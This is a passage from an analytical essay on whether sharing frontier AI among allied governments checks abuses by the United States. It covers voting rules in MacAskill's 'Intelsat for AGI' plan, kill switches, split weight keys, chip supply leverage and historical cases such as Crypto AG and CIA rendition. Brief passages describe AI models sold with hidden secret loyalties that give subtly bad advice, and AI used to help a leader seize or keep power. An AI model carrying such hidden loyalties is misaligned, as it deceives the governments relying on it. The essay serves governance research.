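For an abuse outside the share c, each ally objects and succeeds with probability pq, so it fails to stop the abuse with probability 1 − pq. If the allies act independently, all n fail with probability (1 − pq)^n. Of the three conditions for a check, p covers knowledge and motive, and q covers means.

Let c be 0.4 and p be 0.5. The table gives the chance that an abuse goes unstopped when objections always succeed and when they succeed one time in ten.

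| Number of allies | q = 1 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Four allies whose objections always succeed stop most of the abuses that allies could be expected to stop. It would take about 54 allies whose objections usually fail to do as well, and four of them would achieve very little. The bloc would therefore gain far more by making its existing allies' objections effective than by recruiting more allies whose objections usually fail.

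Adding more like-minded allies can never push the share of abuses that go ahead below c. In this example, 40% go ahead even with a thousand allies who are perfectly informed and able to stop any abuse, because every member gains from those abuses.

A member with different interests lowers c itself. Suppose a fifth ally would be harmed by half of the abuses that benefit everyone else, so that c falls to 0.2. With q = 1, the formula then gives 0.225, compared with 0.42 for a like-minded fifth ally. This overstates the newcomer's effect, because the formula assumes the four original allies might also object to abuses that benefit them. If only the newcomer might object to those, the result is about 0.32, which is still clearly better than 0.42. But a more varied membership hardly matters if objections almost always fail. With q = 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.85 for the newcomer with different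 interests and 0.86 for the like-minded one.

A like-minded ally counts for more under the formula than under the absorption rule. Tsebelis's players know what is being proposed and always use their vetoes in their own interest, so a second player with the same view is redundant. In the formula, an ally may miss an abuse or keep quiet about it, and another ally with the same interests may still object. Real governments do miss abuses, so a like-minded ally with good testers probably adds some check, at least against abuses that it would dislike if it knew about them.

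### What the model leaves out

The formula treats each ally's decision as independent, but allied governments read many of the same intelligence reports and take cues from one another. In the extreme case, they either all object or all stay silent. Four allies with q = 1 then do no better than one, and the chance of an unstopped abuse is still 0.70. But acting together can also raise q, because several allies who threaten to withhold something at once may succeed where each would have failed alone.

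The formula also leaves out deterrence, so it understates the benefit of sharing. Suppose people would like to commit 100 abuses, 40 of which would benefit every member. If the prospect of allied resistance deters 50 of the other 60, only 50 attempts remain. The common share c rises from 0.4 to 0.8, which makes the bloc look much worse even though half of the abuses never happened. Forethought's point that many would-be usurpers are opportunists suggests that this effect could be large, but it would not prevent the 40 abuses that benefit every member.

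The most serious omission is that an ally may help the abuser. When officials wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains the reasoning with Sagan's example of an aircraft. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, each extra guard might be working for the terrorists. If each ally has a 10% chance of helping with an abuse, the chance that at least one helps is about 34% with four allies and 57% with eight.

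Sagan described two further problems, and both could affect an alliance:

- Guards may shirk because they expect others to act. If eight allies each leave the unpleasant job of confronting Washington to the other seven, p might drop from 0.5 to 0.2. With q = 1 the chance of an unstopped abuse would then be 0.50, worse than the 0.44 for four more alert allies.
- People may overcompensate, taking more risks because the extra protection makes them feel safe. American legislators might scrutinise an AI project less closely if they believed that London and Tokyo were watching it.

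Ghaffarzadegan built these effects into a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until security reaches the desired level. Once the simulation allowed for infiltrators, security rose at first but then fell before reaching that level. Shirking made this worse, while overcompensation alone did not cause a decline but left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays the same as their number grows. Ghaffarzadegan had no field data to test it against, and notes that another researcher, Yellman, thinks Sagan overemphasised the dangers. The simulation supports careful vetting more than it supports having as few guards as possible, and the same probably applies to allies.

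### Which premise matters for which abuse

The strong version of the objection, that sharing adds no check on any abuse, holds only if c = 1 or pq = 0 for every ally. The first is implausible, because a faction in Washington could do many things that would hurt allied countries. The second is closer to the situation in 2026, when allies had hardly any means of stopping an abuse, but other arrangements could raise q.

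Some misuse by the host state threatens the allies themselves, such as a coup whose leaders might go on to dominate other countries. The allies then have an obvious motive to resist, so the objection rests almost entirely on the second premise and succeeds only if their dependence leaves them unable to act on that motive. Giving them more means to resist would help even if they all thought alike, since they would all be among the victims.

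It is harder to predict whether allies would check misuse that stays inside the host state, such as the selective prosecution of a president's opponents, because they may neither gain nor lose much from it. Even allies that don't share the president's interests may stay silent out of indifference, especially if they could lose access to frontier models by complaining. Dependence on the host therefore makes allies less likely to object and makes their objections less likely to succeed.

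The first and third premises explain why allies would not check joint misuse, or host-state misuse that benefits the whole bloc at outsiders' expense. The members' interests coincide, or they all gain from keeping others out, so even an ally with a perfect veto would have no reason to use it. Ending its dependence on Washington would not change that. Only a member that stood to lose from the abuse, or that objected to it on principle, would lower c.

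## Can allies stop the host state by vote, veto or supply?

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out one of the most detailed plans for giving allies the means to stop Washington. The United States and eight allies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications network. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are specific enough for readers to count the votes.

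### How Intelsat voted

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the Americans could have built the network alone but chose partners because they wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised their technology was not good enough, and settled for the best terms they could get. They negotiated as a bloc to gain bargaining power, and the Americans insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight.

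Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, estimated from telephone traffic. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, which looks like 61.0% with two digits swapped.) Later members could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing everyone else's share in proportion, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%. Ordinary matters needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone.

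Fourteen kinds of decision needed more than that, including the choice of satellite, the main budgets and the larger contracts. The votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. But if the members had not agreed after sixty days, the required margin on several of the most important matters fell to 8.5 points. At the original shares, the Europeans could therefore delay the United States on these matters for two months, but could not stop it if the other three countries took its side. No combination of allies could pass anything without American votes.

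Forethought notes that, in practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. That may mean that the Americans listened to their partners, or that the partners saw little point in forcing a vote they would lose.

The rules that took effect in 1973 allowed the other members to overrule the United States, the largest member, for the first time. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed either two thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however few votes they had. The United States could still block the first route alone, but it needed three other board members on its side to block the second.

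The United States had promised this renegotiation in 1964 in exchange for a quick deal on good terms, when everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. MacAskill's draft treaty similarly promises that members would replace the interim rules within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came first. But AGI might widen the American lead instead, and five years is a long time to wait for better voting rules if one government is far ahead. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away future influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

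### Counting the votes

The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Shares of ownership would be as follows:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models of their own and get certain benefits in return, would hold 10%.
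- Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Votes are based on ownership, so the United States could settle any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions require two thirds of the votes. In the draft treaty, these decisions include choosing the company that builds the AI, deciding when to deploy a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and setting limits on the values trained into it. One such limit would prevent the AI from being loyal to a single country or person, a rule that a would-be dictator would want to change.

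If all the shares carry votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds. The other eight founders together have just enough to supply them, but if they all refused, the United States could seek the votes from holders of the remaining 33 points. The draft doesn't limit how much one country may buy, so a single rich partner, such as the United Arab Emirates, might hold enough.

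The allies' position gets worse if some shares carry no votes. Companies can own part of the project but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carry votes, or 67.5% of the vote, and could pass major decisions alone. It is unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. The treaty text ties votes to ownership, which suggests it does, but it also lists influence over decisions as an advantage members have over these countries.

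| Who buys the 23% | Do countries in good standing vote? | US share of votes | Extra share the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | None |

The project would also start in one of the last two rows, because nobody would yet have bought any of the 23%. Unless unsold shares counted in the total, the United States could pass any major decision alone on the first day. It would lose that power once more than 78 points carried votes, since 52 is two thirds of 78. To end that power, other countries would have to buy just over one point if countries in good standing vote, or just over 11 points if they don't. Washington would therefore have a reason to encourage companies to buy first. The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion,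 most of which are American.

The allies also could not use their votes to make the United States do anything. The other members together hold at most 48% of the votes, so no proposal could pass without American support. Enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision, so if a president broke the treaty, the other members could not pass a resolution to enforce it.

Some important decisions seem to need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold. Members would need the project's permission to train a very large model outside it, but the draft treaty does not include this permission among its major decisions. The United States could therefore apparently vote to let an American company build a rival system, as long as the company accepted checks that the system could not automate much of AI research. The draft also has no procedure for deciding which decisions are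 major. Under Intelsat's 1971 agreement, the chairman settled disputes over whether a question was procedural, and two thirds of the board members present, each with one vote, could overrule him.

MacAskill defends the American majority as feasible. He thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without any formal say for allies, and that Washington would not accept much less than 52%. He may well be right, but the weighted vote restrains the United States only if enough other countries buy in, and even then Washington needs to win over only a few of them.

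### The consent of the founders

MacAskill's summary of the plan includes a second, much stronger condition for major decisions. At least two thirds of the founding members must agree, with each founder counting equally. If there are nine founders, six must agree, so any four can block a decision, however few votes they have. The United States could not get round them by selling shares to companies or to the Emirates.

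The Five Eyes countries are too few to pass a major decision on their own. They would need at least one of the four chip countries. Those four could block anything by acting together, and so could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Whether allies can stop Washington therefore depends heavily on which governments disagree with it at the same time.

Getting four allies to object is much harder than getting one. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each ally has a 50% chance of objecting to an abuse and that they decide independently. At least one of the eight would then object 99.6% of the time, but at least four would object only 64% of the time. If fear of losing access lowered each ally's chance of objecting to 20%, at least one would still object 83% of the time, but at least four would only 6% of the time. Giving each founder its own veto would be a far stronger check,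 but it would also make it easier for one founder to delay urgent measures to win a concession.

This condition is missing from the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix, which requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. The omission is probably an oversight, since he says the appendix spells out the same plan in more detail. But if governments signed the treaty as drafted, the eight allies would have no founders' veto, only their 15% of the votes.

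Even the stronger rule works only when the United States asks for permission. A president who wanted a personal AI workforce might skip the vote and order the company to supply it, citing national security and leaving the allies to find out later.

### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's plan includes physical controls in case the United States takes over the data centres after AGI exists. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The draft treaty keeps the division of computing power but leaves out the kill switches and the divided weights.

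A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests dividing the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a mathematical method for splitting a secret so that only a large enough group can recover it. In practice the secret would probably be the key that decrypts the weights, since the weights are enormous. In the simplest case, recovering the secret takes two people. Someone draws a random straight line on a graph, uses the point where it crosses the vertical axis to represent the secret, and gives each person a different point on the line. One point doesn't reveal the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. If recovery should take six of the nine founders, the line becomes the curve of a degree-five polynomial, and each founder gets a point on it. Any six points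 are enough to recover the curve, while five reveal nothing about the secret.

Under this arrangement, the United States would have no special power. Any four founders could keep a stored model locked, and six allies could unlock it without American support. This improves on the weighted vote, where nothing happens without that support.

But the split key protects only a stored copy. Computers need the weights in a usable form to train or run the model. The company that builds the model would probably be American, and half of the computers would be on American soil. Officials who controlled the American sites could try to copy the weights while the model was running, or keep a copy from before the project divided the key. Chips that keep data encrypted while they process it might make copying harder. The allies would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips or kept a spare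 copy, because they could not check from London or Seoul.

Kill switches could act faster than anything else in the plan. If one leader could trigger a switch remotely, a data centre might shut down within minutes, long before an emergency summit could meet. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one leader could do this alone or how the switches would work. The obvious weakness is that half the switches would be on land the United States controls. Before moving against its partners, it could send engineers to disconnect those switches, cut outside communications and post guards.

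The switches could also help the country that defects. If every founder can shut down every site, the United States could disable its allies' switches at home and then use its own switches to shut down the data centres abroad, leaving only its half of the computing power running.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches at all. In the newsletter footnote, he describes a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fraction of the project's AI chips and could destroy its own chips at any time. Neither the United States nor the allies could shut down the other's chips. The plan does not specify the fractions. If they matched the founders' shares of ownership, the eight allies could destroy a little over a fifth of the chips, leaving the United States with the rest.

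Any leader would hesitate to do either, because by the time of a crisis allied hospitals and power grids might run on the same computers. The evidence of an American abuse would probably be incomplete, and the president would have an innocent explanation. A false alarm would be very expensive and perhaps end the alliance. A prime minister with a kill switch would have even more reason to be timid than Madison's executive with a veto. The switches seem most useful against an open seizure of the data centres, when nobody can doubt what is happening. They would do little about gradual or disguised misuse.

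### Chips, chemicals and machines

Allied countries already have one means of pressure that doesn't depend on a treaty, because American companies design the best AI chips but can't make them without foreign suppliers. Forethought singles out two that nobody can currently replace: TSMC, which makes advanced chips in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese firms make most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that these machines expose. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors.

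MacAskill leaves Taiwan off his list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely, and would let it join later as "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan would then have no share in the founders' veto, even though its factories would matter most in a supply cut-off.

How soon a supply cutoff would take effect depends on the product. If South Korea stopped selling memory, companies could keep assembling AI processors until their stocks ran out, which would probably take weeks or months. If Japan banned photoresist exports, trouble would also come fairly soon, because photoresist's limited shelf life prevents factories from storing years of it. Withholding new Dutch machines would take much longer to have an effect, because factories could keep using the machines they had and would face a shortage when they tried to expand. If ASML also stopped sending engineers and spare parts, existing machines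 would gradually break down.

None of this would disable the chips the United States already has. If the head of state in Forethought's coup scenario has the computing power he needs when he starts, a shortage a year later would not immediately hinder him. Forethought notes that American dependence on foreign suppliers could end once the United States has its own industry or owns enough chips to develop AGI.

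Joining the project could bring that day closer. Forethought lists a secure supply chain among the benefits to the United States. Allies would promise it chips, give it priority during shortages and persuade ASML and TSMC to expand production. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. In return for votes, the allies would help build up an American stock of chips that makes their own threats to cut off supply less effective. They could ask to deliver in instalments, or to keep more of the chips on their own territory. But the draft's even division of computing power would still leave an enormous amount in the United States.

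Threats to cut off supplies may work better for getting allies into the project than for restraining it later. MacAskill suggests that allies form a coalition before they approach Washington. They could threaten to withhold equipment, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or build a rival system. He argues that these threats need not be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little and the United States would still control most of what happened. That argument doesn't apply to a president who is trying to seize power, because the allies would be asking him to give up everything he wants. Their threats would then have to be credible.

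They would also have to expect retaliation. Washington could hold up parts, because ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego and the big Korean memory factories use American equipment. It could also withdraw the allies' access to frontier models, as it did to everyone abroad in June 2026, perhaps when they needed those models to defend their networks. Micron, an American company, also makes high-bandwidth memory and would no doubt want to sell more of it if Korean supply stopped.

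These allies also depend on the United States for defence. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and hosts American troops. Japan and Germany also host American troops, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. A president who wanted memory shipments resumed might not need to mention trade, because he could publicly question whether the troops should stay. Selling the best equipment to China instead would make even less sense for Japan and South Korea, since they fear China and rely on the United States to protect them.

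Withholding supplies is therefore a poor defence against a fast coup, but it could help against a slower abuse of power. Suppose an American government used frontier AI to weaken elections and courts over three years, while its developers still needed new chips every few months to keep up with rivals. The Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments could together impose heavy economic losses by withholding supplies. American chip companies would lose sales, and they have the money and lawyers to object. In this realistic case, allies might have enough leverage to resist, at least if they dared to act while a shortage would still hurt. This is the best reply so far to the claim that sharing adds no check on any abuse, but the allies would have that leverage even without sharing, because it comes from making things the United States needs. Sharing might help them notice the abuse sooner and coordinate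 their response.

MacAskill expects bolder threats if leaders believe that AI could soon improve itself very rapidly, because countries outside the project would then fear losing all their power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a technology about as important as electricity or flight. Allied leaders who shared that view would be reluctant to risk their alliance with the United States in a confrontation.

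### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

Britain once had a stronger veto on paper than any single ally would have in MacAskill's plan, because it didn't need three other countries to join its objection. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement at Quebec to pool their work on the atomic bomb. In the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, the two governments promise never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent, and not to pass information about it to third parties unless both agree.

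The United States and Britain used the consent procedure in July 1945. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that the committee met at the Pentagon on 4 July, twelve days before the first atomic test. Field Marshal Wilson told the members that the British government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with President Truman at their meeting in Berlin. The committee took note. The published extracts record no British conditions about targets, warnings or timing.

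The Americans asked for Britain's consent, as the agreement required. But Britain was also at war with Japan and wanted it to surrender, so it was unlikely to refuse, and the case doesn't show what the Americans would have done if it had. The agreement gave the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki no say.

Very few people knew the agreement existed. Congress did not learn of it until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). Even in Britain, politicians later disputed who had known. Hansard (1954) records Churchill telling the House of Commons that he had addressed a telegram to the Deputy Prime Minister and the War Cabinet. Herbert Morrison, a member of the wartime cabinet, replied that nobody had told the War Cabinet about the agreement, and that the Cabinet Office had confirmed this.

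A second promise, made personally between leaders, was even more fragile. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

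The British soon found that the collaboration gave them little. Arneson summarises the quarrel for the State Department in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain wanted help to build plutonium plants, but Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. In 1946 Congress also passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted what American officials could share.

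In July 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to split new uranium ore equally. Britain received far more than it could use at the time, while the American programme ran short. By late 1947 Britain had 3,250 tons of uranium, which gave it the kind of supply leverage that the Netherlands or South Korea might have today.

In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Forrestal described a November 1947 meeting about how to deal with the consent clause. Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, met two senators and Robert Lovett, the second-ranking official at the State Department. Lovett said Britain had wanted the clause partly because it feared reprisals if the Americans used the bomb in Europe. He now wanted to scrap the clause and move most of the British uranium to Canada, for storage or for American use. He added that the Canadians were quite willing to help Washington persuade the British.

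Britain badly needed American money. Senator Vandenberg, one of the two, asked whether the Americans could link Marshall Plan aid to deliveries of strategic materials. At the end of the meeting he said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to England if Lovett did not achieve his aims. The memorandum does not show that anyone passed this threat on to the British, though they may have understood the pressure without being told.

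On 7 January 1948 the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a new arrangement, and Britain lost its veto less than four and a half years after getting it. In return, the governments agreed to share information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed, but the Americans then shared less than the British wanted. Britain also gave up most of its bargaining power over uranium in the settlement, as the United States consistently received most of the uranium available for allocation and British stocks fell to what the country needed for current operations.

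Britain may have thought this a reasonable trade, since it wanted American information and money and had few other sources of either. Its experience is only one case, and a public treaty on AI would differ from a secret wartime agreement. Eight allies could refuse together, whereas Britain was alone, and officials would be unlikely to lose track of a treaty that Congress had approved. But some of the pressure to end Britain's veto came from Congress. Nobody had asked Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper to approve the veto, and once they learned of it, they wanted to end it. An AI treaty would need the support of people like them from the start, and of their successors for as long as the allies relied on it.

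## Could allied governments misuse frontier AI together?

Britain had little reason to veto the use of the atomic bomb, since it also wanted Japan to surrender. Allies can likewise agree on an abuse of AI, and then none of them will use a veto or a kill switch. In the earlier formula, c is the share of these cases.

Governments can misuse power jointly in at least four ways. They can act together against outsiders, do for a partner what the partner's own law forbids, enable another government's abuse by providing territory or data or by keeping quiet about it, or help a friendly leader stay in power. The best-documented cases involve intelligence services and predate frontier AI.

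### Acting together against outsiders

For decades the Swiss company Crypto AG sold governments machines for encrypting their messages. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. According to *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation that draws on the two agencies' internal histories, they bought it in 1970 for about $5.75 million, each paying half, and split the profits every year. More than 120 countries used the machines.

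Crypto made secure encryption machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. The machines hid messages with a stream of characters that looked random, but in the weakened models the stream repeated often enough for experts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to find the pattern. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded came from Crypto machines.

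Some of this spying had aims that most people would accept, such as following Iran's leaders while Iranian militants held American hostages. But the Americans also spied on Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all members of NATO. This dismayed the West Germans, but they remained partners for about twenty years. They had also agreed to shut France out of the purchase when the CIA insisted. The Five Eyes never admitted Germany, so Crypto gave it closer ties to American intelligence than it could easily get elsewhere. At least four other states (Israel, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom) knew of the operation or received intelligence from it.

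Frontier AI would let partners read far more of what they intercept, because they would no longer need a human translator or analyst for each message. An allied bloc might also sell outsiders models rigged with the secret loyalties that Forethought warns about, and keep clean versions for its members. The two agencies wanted flaws in the cipher machines that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that Crypto could blame on human error. A model that gave a foreign ministry slightly bad advice before trade talks would be even harder to catch, since clean models make mistakes too.

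The Soviet Union and China suspected that Crypto AG had ties to the West and never bought its machines. Countries with good AI models of their own could similarly refuse the bloc's models, so misuse would mostly harm countries with no alternative.

### Doing for a partner what its own law forbids

Many countries protect their own residents from surveillance better than they protect foreigners. Two allies could exploit this by spying on each other's residents and exchanging the results. Critics suspected the Five Eyes of something like this in the late 1990s. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revived the suspicion by leaking documents about the American programmes Prism, which collects data from internet companies, and Upstream, which intercepts communications as they cross the internet.

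Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups challenged the British intelligence agencies at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints against them. According to the tribunal's judgment in *Liberty/Privacy No 2* (2014), the government confirmed only that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had received Prism material from the Americans, so the judges worked mostly from assumed facts.

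The groups won in February 2015. According to Privacy International's *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, says UK surveillance tribunal*, the tribunal had never before ruled against the intelligence services in its 15 years. But the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty & Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015) is a narrow judgment:

- It faulted the secrecy of the rules. The judges had examined the rules in a closed hearing and thought them adequate, but the public had no way of knowing what they were. Once the government disclosed their substance during the case, the judges declared that the sharing complied with human rights law.
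- The declaration covered only the communications of people in the United Kingdom.
- The rules already barred the agencies from using a foreign partner to circumvent British warrant law deliberately. They could request raw intercepts without a British warrant only in exceptional circumstances, with a minister's personal approval, and the government said this had never happened.

The case tightened one safeguard. If the agencies obtained bulk material without a warrant, they would not search it for people known to be in Britain unless a minister personally approved.

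So the ruling does not show that Britain used the NSA to escape its own law. *GCHQ-NSA intelligence sharing unlawful, tribunal rules* (Reidy, 2017) reproduces a statement in which Privacy International and Bytes for All, a Pakistani organisation, still argued that publishing a few of the rules was not enough to make the sharing lawful. They planned to go to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 that court found fault with Britain's own bulk interception, but not with its rules for receiving foreign intelligence.

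Those rules restricted requests only for unanalysed communications, while their requirements for storing and handling material also covered analysed communications. Frontier AI could make that difference much more important. When analysis takes a team weeks, an agency will often want the raw data. With frontier AI, a partner could search the messages of another country's residents in minutes and send that country's agency a list of people likely to organise a strike. The receiving agency would not have requested any intercepts, and its lawyers could argue that a prediction is not a communication.

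A government could also send data abroad to get around its own laws. If those laws barred the police from using AI to profile protesters, an ally without such a ban could run the model for them.

### Lending territory, data or silence

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA, without any legal process, held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and handed others to foreign governments for interrogation, a practice known as extraordinary rendition. In *Globalizing Torture*, a report for the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal campaign group, Singh (2013) counted 136 reported victims of the two practices and as many as 54 foreign governments that reportedly took part. The US Senate's intelligence committee, in a report released in 2014, counted only people the CIA itself had held. In *Al Nashiri v. Lithuania* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights gives the committee's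 figures as 119 detainees, 39 of whom underwent the CIA's "enhanced" interrogation techniques, a list that included waterboarding.

Governments contributed to the CIA's torture scheme in different ways. The Nation's *Fifty-four Nations Are Implicated in a CIA Torture Scheme* notes that Poland and Thailand allowed secret prisons on their territory, Sweden and Macedonia handed over suspects, and Belgium, Iceland and Denmark let the flights use their airports or airspace. Canada supplied information that led to one of its citizens, Maher Arar, being taken to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. The 54 also include Syria and Iran, so governments can help with the same abuse without being allies or even on good terms. Singh warns that secrecy made it impossible to corroborate every claim.

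The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on a rendition in December 2012. The court's factsheet *Secret detention sites* (2024) describes the complaint of Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, who said he was locked in a hotel in Macedonia for 23 days before the CIA flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan. The court found that Macedonia had violated his rights.

Courts later ruled against Poland, Romania and Lithuania for hosting secret CIA prisons. The European Implementation Network's *CIA programme of extraordinary rendition and secret detention* (2017) gives the date when two prisoners arrived in Poland, and ITV's *Romania and Lithuania hosted secret CIA jails, European court rules* (2018) gives the dates for the prisons in Romania and Lithuania. Romania denied hosting one.

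| Host country and prisoner | Detention began | Judgment | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: Al Nashiri and Abu Zubaydah | December 2002 | July 2014 | 12 years |
| Romania: Al Nashiri | September 2003 | May 2018 | 15 years |
| Lithuania: Abu Zubaydah | February 2005 (prison opened) | May 2018 | 13 years |
| Lithuania: Al Nashiri | October 2005 (as he alleged) | July 2026 | 21 years |

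In another Lithuanian case, decided in January 2024, the court ordered an effective investigation and compensation for Mustafa al-Hawsawi, according to REDRESS's *Landmark Ruling Highlights Lithuanian Complicity in CIA Torture*. The 2026 judgment requires Lithuania to seek assurances that the United States will not execute Al Nashiri, who is still at Guantánamo Bay. American classification rules prevented the judges from hearing Al Nashiri's own account, so his lawyers had to reconstruct much of what happened from documents that had gradually become available since 2009.

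Few people were held accountable for this. Singh found that by early 2013, only Italy had convicted officials and only Canada had apologised to a victim. Canada, Sweden, Australia and the United Kingdom had paid compensation. American courts had dismissed Arar's and El-Masri's lawsuits.

With frontier AI, an ally could lend a data centre instead of a prison. If a judge or Congress stopped a president from running a surveillance system at home, he might run it on a friendly country's computers. MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States as a safeguard, but a president could use the same sites to evade those limits. They would be easier to hide than prisons because they need no flights or prisoners, and the ally could plausibly claim not to know what the United States was doing there.

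An ally could also hand over its residents' phone, health or border records for the host state's models to search. Staying silent about misuse would be even easier. For example, a government testing institute might learn that officials were using a model to plan political arrests and leave this out of its report.

### Helping a friendly leader stay in power

In 1953 the CIA and Britain's MI6 worked together to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and the Shah remained in power until 1979. American intelligence later used Crypto AG's machines to follow the assassination campaigns of friendly South American dictators. Miller notes that the internal histories largely leave out what the United States knew about abuses by the company's customers and what it did about them. He raises the possibility that it sometimes kept quiet to protect a valuable source, but does not establish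 that it did.

Foreign governments helping an unpopular ruler have usually had to send soldiers, money or agents, which other people may notice. An ally with frontier AI could supply propaganda, surveillance of the opposition and strategic advice over the internet. If developers in the leader's own country refused to build a system loyal to him, the ally could have a company abroad build it. Two leaders might also host each other's election operations, where regulators in the country holding the election could not inspect them.

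If one allied government used AI to help another member's leader stay in power, the victims would live inside the alliance, and some of them vote, which gives allied governments a reason for caution. If the leader lost anyway, his successor would have a strong reason to retaliate against the government that had helped him. Better AI weakens this deterrent because it makes the leader less likely to lose.

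### The originator's consent

Intelligence services usually share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the supplier's consent. Officials call this originator control, or the third-party rule. The Quebec Agreement's clause on third parties was a version of it. The rule protects against careless recipients, who could expose an informant or reveal which codes the supplier can read. Services would share much less without some protection of this kind.

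But the rule that a country needs the supplier's permission to pass on shared intelligence also protects a supplier that is doing something wrong. Suppose a classified American report shows British officials that an agency in Washington is using a frontier model to look for compromising material on opposition politicians. Britain then knows enough to act as a check, and may want to. But it needs permission from the government it wants to accuse before it can warn Congress, Japan or the public. If it speaks anyway, it may lose future intelligence and perhaps its access to the models. It may not even be free to tell its own parliament if the Americans count a parliamentary committee as a third party.

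Sharing can therefore leave an ally less free to speak. A government can openly discuss an abuse it reads about in a newspaper, but once it has received a secret briefing on the same subject, its officials have to avoid confirming anything they learned there. Britain's long-standing policy is to neither confirm nor deny claims about its intelligence operations, even those that come from leaks, unless the government has officially confirmed them.

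A testing agreement between allies could include an exception that lets any tester who finds evidence of specified abuses send it to named members of Congress and to a court, without asking the agency involved. The host state would have to accept this in advance, when it has no particular scandal to hide.

### Why more members make collusion harder

Economists have studied a similar problem among companies that fix prices. Stigler (1964) assumed that firms in a concentrated industry want to collude to maximise their joint profits, and asked why collusion is impossible for many firms and works much better in some circumstances than in others. He argued that the members must police their agreement, which is hard because they lack information. Each can gain by secretly cutting its price, and the others see only that they have lost some customers, which could also be bad luck.

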